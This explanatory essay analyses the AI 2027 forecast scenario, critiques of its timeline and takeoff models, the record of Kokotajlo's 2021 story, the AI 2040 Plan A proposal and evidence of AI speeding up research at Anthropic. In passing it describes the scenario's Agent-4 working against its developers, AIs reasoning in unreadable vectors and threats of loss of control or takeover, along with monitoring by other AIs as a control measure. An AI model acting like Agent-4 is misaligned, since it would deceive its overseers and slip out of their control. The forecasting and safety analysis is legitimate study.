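1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5

In *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) were more cautious about AI of roughly this level. They considered agents that score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. They thought the best people could achieve about that score. Jurkovic guessed that such agents would make algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. In one of their examples, researchers become 50% more productive but algorithms improve only 15% faster, because there is not enough computing power for all the extra experiments.

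Kokotajlo and colleagues expected Agent-1 to score only 1.3 on RE-Bench but gave it a gain near the top of that range. Some of the difference comes from the starting point, since Jurkovic thought AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% in 2024. OpenBrain also trained Agent-1 specifically for this work. Even so, 1.5 looks more like an optimistic figure than a middle one.

### Agent-2 and Agent-3

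At the end of the 2026 chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their forecast up to that point is "substantially more grounded than what follows". The scenario then goes from Agent-2 to superintelligence in a single year.

In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 on video games, coding problems and research tasks, and updates the model every day. It also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated the cost at about $4 billion a year, assuming 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour.

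Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste, or skill at choosing what to study, is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Each researcher now manages a team of AIs, much like the virtual engineers Kokotajlo described in 2023. He thought then that they could speed up research tenfold, but Agent-2 only triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use.

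By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain make two breakthroughs, which lead to Agent-3. One lets the model carry its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, without having to write them in words. Each word or part of a word in a written chain of thought holds about 17 bits of information, and the new method might pass on more than 1,000 times as much.

The other breakthrough is a much better form of iterated distillation and amplification, a way for a model to learn from its own best work. It repeats two steps:

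1. **Amplification.** The developer takes a model, M0, and spends far more computing power on each problem. The model might think for longer, use tools, consult other copies or make many attempts, from which the developer keeps only the best. The combined system, Amp(M0), gives better answers but is slow and expensive.
2. **Distillation.** The developer trains a new model, M1, to reach the same answers quickly and cheaply. It then amplifies M1 and starts again.

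Suppose M0 solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, and a test can identify the correct solutions. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The developer can train M1 on those successes until it usually solves such problems on the first try, then move on to harder ones. AlphaGo, an AI that became superhuman at the board game Go, learned this way. It searched through many possible moves to find a good one, then learned to choose such moves more directly.

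All this depends on the test, because if it accepts work that only looks good, M1 will learn to produce more of that. Developers had used early versions of the method for years on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. In the scenario, the models of 2027 can also judge less clear-cut work, including its overall quality, well enough for the method to work. That is a big assumption. If it is wrong, the method might produce a superb programmer with poor research taste.

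In AI 2027, Agent-3 is at first a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. That is four copies for each coder, although a footnote gives roughly eight. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because they have the skills to manage the AI teams. Research taste has been harder to train than coding, partly because it takes longer to find out whether a choice was good.

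With coding automated, OpenBrain can quickly build exercises that teach these missing skills. In one, a thousand copies of Agent-3 share a few hundred chips and try to make progress on research problems, scoring higher for more impressive results.

### Was March 2027 a reasonable date?

When AI 2027 was published, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, both later than in the scenario. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later.

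Lifland and Jurkovic used two models. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In March 2025, AI could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and they estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to reach a task length of 1.5 months on METR's tasks. Lifland thought it would need to reach ten years, partly to allow for differences between those tasks and real work.

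They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how much this matters, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out any help from AI and the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap.

| Task length needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
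| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The accelerating curve was the main target of titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that the doubling times add up to a finite number:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the curve reaches tasks of infinite length, no matter where it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. titotal also objected that the modellers treated the 10% figure as certain and hardly tested the model against past data.

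Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve, admitted that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical results, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended the general approach, arguing that there was not enough data to test every important factor, so forecasters had to use their judgement. He also thought acceleration was plausible because an AI that could do a 100-year project would need few new skills to do a 1,000-year one. Even without built-in acceleration, he thought the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 10%.

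*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement about how closely such a model has to match past data, and judges that titotal sometimes asked for too much. But titotal's nanoseconds example is hard to dismiss. It doesn't show that 2027 was impossible, but it suggests that the model's dates came largely from its authors' beliefs about acceleration, so the calculations supported 2027 less than they seemed to.

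The website for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* now carries several corrections. In July 2025, its authors wrote that changes to their forecast had moved the median 1.5 years later, but that a superhuman coder in 2027 remained a serious possibility. In December, they replaced the graph of AI's progress because they had made a mistake in generating the original curve.

That month, Lifland and Jurkovic also disclosed a programming error in how their forecast calculated AI's effect on research speed before AI can do all the coding. In their example, the multiplier on research speed starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with the superhuman coder. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. The error had made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months too early.

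A replacement model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The lower estimate most weakens the figures for Agent-1 and Agent-2, because those systems have to speed up research while people still do some of the coding.

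### Why 50,000 coders only quadruple the pace

With Agent-3, coding takes hardly any time, so the pace of research depends on the other steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the overall speedup by listing what a developer could do differently with almost unlimited coding labour.

| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Give the most important project all the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
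| Run smaller experiments and favour research that needs fewer chips | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Find bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Test more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Rely on identical copies that share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives almost exactly their result:

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

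They lowered this to 5 for the forecast, and the scenario itself uses 4.

Most of the gain comes from using chips better. Before Agent-3, a developer that gave its best team all its chips, instead of a fifth of them, might speed that team up by only 1.5 times, because the chips would do little useful work while people wrote the next program. If the next program were ready almost at once, the same change might make the team five times faster. Adding another 50,000 coders would help much less, because OpenBrain would soon run out of chips for their experiments.

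Some critics use Amdahl's law to argue for a stricter limit. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, they say, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes researchers keep doing the same things. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress without running any of them faster. They are right, but their reply applies much more to Agent-4 than to Agent-3, whose weakness is in choosing experiments.

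### When people stop directing the work

By June 2027 the multiplier is 10, so OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. It uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% for their experiments. The copies write, test and release code without supervision, run huge numbers of small experiments every day and report the results up a chain of AI managers.

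Most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully. Some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, and others just watch the performance figures rise. The best researchers have stopped coding, but their planning and research taste are still useful. Many of their ideas are not, and the AIs often answer a suggestion with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. These researchers work in shifts to keep up, because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months.

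Even so, research would slow by 50% if all the people left. Losing the AIs would cut algorithmic progress to a tenth of its pace, so OpenBrain is past parity on Cotra's test. It has not reached supremacy, where research would go faster without people. A small group of humans who account for half the pace of research still have a lot of influence over it, at least if they understand what the AIs are doing. But the AIs' work is becoming harder to understand, and as early as April, people needed several days to check one day of Agent-3's work.

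Managers also start asking Agent-3 for advice on strategy, such as how to divide the company's resources. They are sceptical at first, but Agent-3 builds a good record on short-term decisions. By August the multiplier is 25.

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year's work every week. Algorithmic progress is also 50 times faster, which gives OpenBrain about a year of progress every week.

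The staff can barely follow what the AIs are doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the staff's role to that of OpenBrain's board of directors, which can ask questions, approve plans and replace managers but doesn't run the company. By then, Agent-4 also controls much of OpenBrain's day-to-day operation.

This amounts to a full handover, and it happens sometime between June and September without anyone choosing a date. People keep their formal authority. In October, OpenBrain and the government set up a joint committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 after researchers find signs that it is working against them. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs its successor.

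### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff supplement divides the rest of the route into three steps. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to make the necessary software improvements without help from AI and with a fixed supply of chips. They then worked out how much AI would shorten that time.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
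|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

Four years of human research would take about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. The multiplier rises gradually from 5 to 25, and the median time in their simulation is just under four months. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case this step would take no time.

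The multiplier of 25 comes mainly from small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined that every researcher worked 30 times faster, which would leave each with only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their usual computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading developers, whose work needs more chips, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the usual computing power. This gave them a speed-up of about 7 (30 × 0.22). Their formula, 0.4^1.48, gives about 26%, which would make the speed-up nearly 8, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the survey.

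They then multiplied by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best. Finally, they took off roughly half because the copies would share blind spots:

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

The 2.5 is based on the answers of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone were as good as the company's best employee as it would if everyone were as good as the median employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root because a real company already has a mixture of both kinds of employee.

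A separate survey of five current and former employees of leading developers gave a similar result, 24. But when Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the list of improvements they had used for the superhuman coder, they got 417. They rejected this as too high and acknowledged that the same problem was a reason to doubt their figure for the coder.

The next multiplier depends on research taste. The eight friends thought that better taste alone would make a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. That makes it about ten times as productive as the best human (3.25² ≈ 10.6) and gives a multiplier of 250. For superintelligence, they estimated that a further 1.25 of these tenfold steps would multiply the pace by about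 18. They reduced this to 8 because improvements get harder to find, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

They derived the 19 years in the table in a similar way. Suppose AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher takes ten years of human research, and AI as good as the best takes another five. The total has then grown by a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more:

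15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the earlier step had taken ten years instead of five, this one would take 60. The 95-year estimate for the last step is even less certain, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years.

### Enough researchers, too few chips

Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, expected a much smaller explosion. They argued that because research also needs experiments and data, better AI researchers probably wouldn't find improvements fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Even if they did at first, Epoch's researchers expected the acceleration to fade before software became ten times as efficient.

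Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that chips matter but thought the returns would stay high for longer. On their figures, each doubling of all past research yields about four doublings in the value of the AI's work. They gave Davidson's latest estimate as 1.2 doublings. They thought he had given too little weight to new abilities, since older methods might never produce some of them, however much computing power a developer used. This is possible, but the contribution of new abilities is much harder to measure than the fall in computing power needed for an ability that AI already has.

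OpenBrain tries to find more chips for experiments. In the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, the share of computing power for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The share for running AI researchers rises from 1% in 2024 to 6% in early 2027 and then stays there, because adding more researchers would leave each one even less computing power to work with.

The shortage of chips for experiments is still severe. According to the compute forecast, a leading developer in 2024 had about 10,000 high-end chips for experiments and perhaps 1,000 employees, or ten chips per employee. In the third quarter of 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of about 3.4 million of those chips. But 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working 50 times faster than people are equal to 15 million researchers at human speed, which leaves less than a quarter of a chip for each. To make a year of progress every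 week, Agent-4 has to learn far more from each experiment than people did.

Outside forecasters thought even much smaller gains than OpenBrain's were unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would begin to grow three times as fast. Even if tests showed AI beating human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the median estimates were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, tripling the growth rate requires an algorithmic progress multiplier of 5, which OpenBrain passes between March and June.

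The AI Futures Project has since added another source of delay to its model. Most software improvements help only after a developer has trained an AI with them, so a discovery made in an afternoon may not produce a better AI researcher for weeks. This change lowers the model's estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

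## What later scenarios took from the 2021 story, and what its record supports

Kokotajlo's first choice of title for AI 2027 was "What 2027 Looks Like". The success of the 2021 story had inspired the project, and he saw the new scenario as "(sort of) fulfilling a promise" to finish that story, which he had published without a conclusion. Discussions with his team convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. He kept another of his favourites, "What superintelligence looks like", as an unofficial subtitle.

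### What AI 2027 kept, added and dropped

The method carried over as well. Kokotajlo told Collier that it was very similar for both stories.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Scott Alexander called the 2021 story the "prequel" to AI 2027. He said the heads of AI companies were forecasting AGI within a few years, which sounded crazy to people whose chatbots could do little more than a Google search. He and his co-authors wanted AI 2027 to supply the "transitional fossils", meaning the month-by-month steps from those chatbots to AGI.

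Other links between the two stories are guesswork. Both include a stock market boom in 2026 and workers who lose their jobs to AI, but these similarities could simply reflect beliefs that Kokotajlo still held four years later. Alexander hints in Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo because of the 2021 story, which is plausible, but his only evidence is the order of events. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the post was helpful and seemed about right, but he doesn't claim that any of them changed what they built because of it.

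AI 2027's most important addition to the 2021 story is a feedback loop in which OpenBrain, the scenario's leading developer, uses its AI to speed up the research that produces the AI's successor. AI 2027 also continues to superintelligence, has two endings, and includes far more numbers, which the AI Futures Project displays beside the text. For 2026, these include $35 billion in revenue for OpenBrain and $1 trillion in worldwide spending on AI infrastructure.

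Propaganda is one of the 2021 story's main subjects, but it is absent from AI 2027's chapters on 2025 and 2026. Those chapters have no newsfeeds that nudge people's opinions and no internet divided between ideologies. Their politics is about chips, spies and the race with China. Propaganda may have been dropped because Alexander already counted it among the failed forecasts by the time AI 2027 came out, but Kokotajlo has also said that the team deleted many subplots for lack of space.

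Video games also have a smaller role in AI 2027, where they are one of several kinds of training task. Shortly before the scenario came out, Kokotajlo said the main change he would make to his old forecasts for 2025 and 2026 was to put less emphasis on games, both as a product and as a way to train AI.

Kokotajlo considers AI 2027 the more "toned down" of the two stories, and he thinks this is because it had several authors and went through more scrutiny. A reader had told him that the 2021 story seemed surprisingly prescient while AI 2027 seemed ordinary. Kokotajlo guessed that two-thirds of this difference came from how much the reader had learned about AI since 2021, and one-third from AI 2027 being more cautious.

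### An hour's grading

In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, Jonny Spicer graded the 2021 story's chapters for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He listed every claim he could reasonably treat as a meaningful prediction, including some vague ones, such as the claim that hype would be building in 2022.

Spicer scored each prediction's correctness as 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if clearly right. He also scored difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on. He took this system from a report by the research group Arb on the records of famous futurists.

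| Chapter | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Average correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row corrects Spicer's totals. He lists 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33, but gives the overall total as 35. His yearly figures sum to 19, 9 and 7, which do add up to 35. A reader noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that the total should be 37. Spicer also reported an average correctness of 1.43, but the counts in his table give 1.34. He changed several scores after showing an early version to Eli Lifland, so he may not have updated every figure.

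On the corrected figures, 54% of the predictions were right and 20% were wrong. That is a good result for a story whose author never meant each sentence as a separate forecast. Spicer noted that every prediction he marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo got none of the easy ones wrong.

But Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading, less than two minutes per prediction. He relied mostly on intuition and sometimes did a quick Google search. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, did not check all the scores carefully and doesn't endorse them all. When Spicer used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for predictions in the same text, it found two valid ones he had missed, so the number of predictions also depends on the grader.

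Graders can also disagree about whether a forecast came true. Spicer thought one of the three most impressive predictions was that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. Collier counted it as a partial miss because developers did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute this. Spicer was also impressed by the prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. As evidence, he first cited a model that had used only 3.5 × 10^24, about a fourteenth of the forecast. A reader pointed him to Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10^25, much closer to the forecast.

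Spicer thought the least accurate predictions were that hype would begin to fade in 2024 and that new fabs would ease the chip shortage. He counted seven new fabs between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

For comparison, Arb's report gave Isaac Asimov an average correctness of 0.82. Spicer called this comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov wrote about events 36 years away on average. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell with each chapter, which Spicer thought was to be expected.

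Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo had done better on technical claims than on effects on society, and had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Of the predictions Spicer quotes, only the one about automating interpretability involves AI doing research on AI.

### What the record can and cannot support

The AI Futures Project uses the 2021 story to support AI 2027. On the scenario's website, it lists "previous forecasting successes" among its sources. It admits that Kokotajlo got many things wrong in 2021 but calls the story surprisingly successful overall. It gives four examples: chain of thought, the use of more computing power when a model answers a question, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million.

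Alexander praised the record more strongly in his introduction to AI 2027. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then conceded that this was not literally true and listed three errors: the chip controls came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI mastered Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted wave of propaganda did not appear. He also wrote that the story came two years before ChatGPT, although the gap was about 16 months. On the podcast, he said that forecasts like AI 2027 usually end in total humiliation, but that Kokotajlo's success with the 2021 story made him optimistic. Kokotajlo thought Alexander was hyping the old story a bit too much.

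None of the website's four examples involves AI speeding up AI research. Suppose a reader in 2025 wonders whether Kokotajlo is right about trends in AI, about takeoff, or about neither. The second column below shows the probabilities the reader starts with, and the third shows how likely Kokotajlo would be to write a story as accurate as the 2021 one in each case. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

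| Kokotajlo is right about | Probability before seeing the record | Chance of such a good record | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends and takeoff | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Trends only | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Neither | 50% | 5% | 9% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. For each row, the reader multiplies the first probability by the chance of the record, then divides by the sum of all three results:

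0.20 × 0.50 / (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.025) ≈ 0.36

The record is a reason to take Kokotajlo's view of takeoff more seriously, but only because it makes "neither" much less likely. The odds between "trends and takeoff" and "trends only" stay at 2 to 3, because the published chapters end before takeoff and both kinds of forecaster could have written them and been right equally often. Even if the record ruled out "neither" completely, the reader's confidence in the takeoff forecast would rise no higher than 40%.

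The two chances in the table might not be exactly equal, because Kokotajlo thinks he overestimated how much AI would help with chip design, the one growing feedback loop in the 2021 story. This was a single vague forecast, so it counts only slightly against him.

Other people could also claim credit for much of this forecasting record, including any insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought the story seemed about right in 2021, whatever they believed about takeoff.

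The best reply is that forecasting skill carries over from one question to another. Kokotajlo has said that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things before others do, then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. He noticed early that chatbots could become agents. Someone with that habit might also be right that AI developers would use those agents for their own research, and that this would make it much faster.

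A reader who finds this convincing would start with different numbers, such as 40% and 10% in the first two rows. The same record would then raise confidence in the takeoff forecast from 40% to 73%. So the argument is about how closely the two abilities go together, which we can't determine from the 2021 story.

There is some reason to doubt that understanding AI trends and predicting dates accurately go together very closely. Kokotajlo told Collier that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and several people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by early 2026. They presumably understood the trends well, yet their dates were too early. But Kokotajlo added that far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction for years before starting to expect it in the 2030s. He thought the "sensible moderates" had done badly over the previous decade.

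Collier objected that AI 2027 makes extraordinary claims, which need extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo accepted a version of this but thought people often misjudge which claims are extraordinary. He gave the example of some economists who think no economy can grow by more than 10% a year because none has done so for long, even though growth today is already much faster than in the distant past. Collier answered that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live through an Industrial Revolution.

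Kokotajlo suggested that readers ask how much the 2021 story would have seemed like science fiction to them in 2021, then compare that with how AI 2027 seems now. The comparison is useful to someone who rejects AI 2027 because it sounds strange, since much of the earlier story would also have sounded strange and then came true. But the comparison is not evidence of how fast research will go when AI does it.

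When Collier asked how far the 2021 story's record should move her towards thinking he was generally right, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He regards AI 2027 as more speculative than the 2021 story, and he would consider it a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the earlier story did in 2025.

### A scenario about slowing the research down

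The AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the scenario called for slowing AI research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. According to *ai 2040 plan a thread*, the scenario was written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. All but Halstead and Greenblatt had also written AI 2027.

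Like the earlier stories, Plan A goes year by year, but the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the authors assume the US government does what they recommend. In their method, which they call scenario scrutiny, a policy's supporters write out in detail how it would work and may find flaws they had overlooked. In 2021, Kokotajlo made much the same case for vignettes.

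In Plan A, developers would create superintelligence in 2030 if nobody stopped them. That year was the median forecast of Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner. In an interview recorded that July, he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare several reasons for not letting AI automate its own development as fast as it can. People could lose control of the resulting systems. If they kept control, the head of the company that built the systems could end up with an obedient army of superintelligences and enough power to take over the country. Russia and China might also fear an attack on their governments, which would increase the risk of war.

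He told Rodriguez that AI developers were automating their own jobs first, and that the world would be much better off if they automated those jobs last. A company that automates its own research first can get far ahead of what the public understands or has access to, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

Plan A prevents this through an agreement between the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's first principle as a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. AI can still help with research, but the two governments limit how capable it may become and raise the limit together. They also steer companies towards improving AI mostly through larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because data centres are easier to monitor than ideas, which spread quickly and are hard to take back.

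In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that inspectors would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and have them moved to data centres that both countries can audit. The authors estimate that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. This is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence much longer than that.

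Developers would also have to open their research to everyone. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher writes that anyone outside a company could see almost everything its AI researchers see, including training code and model designs. Outsiders could also run any experiment the company's staff can run. Model weights, the numbers needed to copy a model, would stay secret, as would customers' data.

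The METR researcher had just spent months investigating the risk that AI companies would lose control of their systems. METR had to decide in advance what to ask and show how each question related to that risk. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Full openness would remove this problem, but companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher therefore expects the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

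Some readers also objected that published research could help someone discover an algorithm so efficient that a small group could build dangerous AI on modest hardware. Plan A argues that companies will have less reason to look for breakthroughs if they can't keep them secret. One critic replied that secrecy had never been the main incentive, since Google freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The plan may be weakest here, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell which published idea will turn out to be dangerous.

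In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs research alignment inside guarded data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor these AI researchers and report anything suspicious to people. Unlike OpenBrain, developers also keep the AIs' chains of thought readable.

Plan A therefore includes AI taking over AI research, but unlike in AI 2027, people decide when it happens and can wait if they aren't satisfied that it is safe. Around 2040, governments give trusted AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says this timing is partly for the sake of the story and that the wait could last until 2100 if the AIs needed that long to be sure.

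Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thought the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if governments adopted it. He told Lawfare that he possibly regretted having almost nothing important happen in the scenario until the deal with China. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 and some other modest reforms before the deal, but the race continues. He had come to think that serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely.

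Supporters again cited the 2021 story. Alexander mentioned Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" in his introduction. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the 2021 story as remarkably similar to the real 2026, though he added that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. The story's record is weaker support for Plan A than for AI 2027, because a person can be good at predicting what developers will build without being good at designing a treaty, and the 2021 story contains no successful international agreement on AI.

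It will also be hard to build a similar record from Plan A. If governments ignore its advice, events will differ from the story without showing that the advice was bad. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates them. Plan A's clearest forecast is that if governments don't intervene, developers will automate their own research and reach superintelligence in about 2030.

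## AI inside developers in 2025 and 2026, compared with both stories

Developers had begun to automate their own work well before Plan A came out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied it into their files. Coding agents then began to write and edit entire files, and by mid-2026 agents at Anthropic ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. In a possible later stage, Claude, the company's AI model, would build and train its own successors. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

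On average, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would have written about 88% of the code. The true share is probably higher, since people with good coding agents tend to write less by hand.

Code output can grow faster than research output. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and every result needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the rest of their work, and would produce twice as many results and twice as much code. A reader gave roughly this example in a comment on a LessWrong post about the figure. Thomas Kwa of METR, who wrote the post, noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. On this reasoning, an eightfold increase in code means that Anthropic now writes much more code for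 each result. Its staff may be testing many ideas that nobody would have bothered to code before, while finding good ones about as often.

Staff have also estimated how much AI speeds them up. By early 2026, Anthropic had surveyed its technical staff and found a median coding speed-up of 2 times. In April, the average was 4 times. In October, staff used emoji reactions to vote in informal Slack polls. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

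The rise is striking, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's controlled trial of early-2025 coding tools, open-source programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, coarse questions and framing. The Slack polls were even more casual, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

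### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this activity was producing better models faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team, working the combined hours of two or three full-time employees, was at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

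Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

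The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most of the company's employees got access.

Since October 2025, the scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, so a year has brought nearly two years' worth of earlier progress. The unreleased models matter a good deal here. With only the public models, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a reader could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and then carried on at the old rate. He didn't find that argument plausible once the unreleased models were on the graph. ("RSI" in his title stands for recursive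 self-improvement.)

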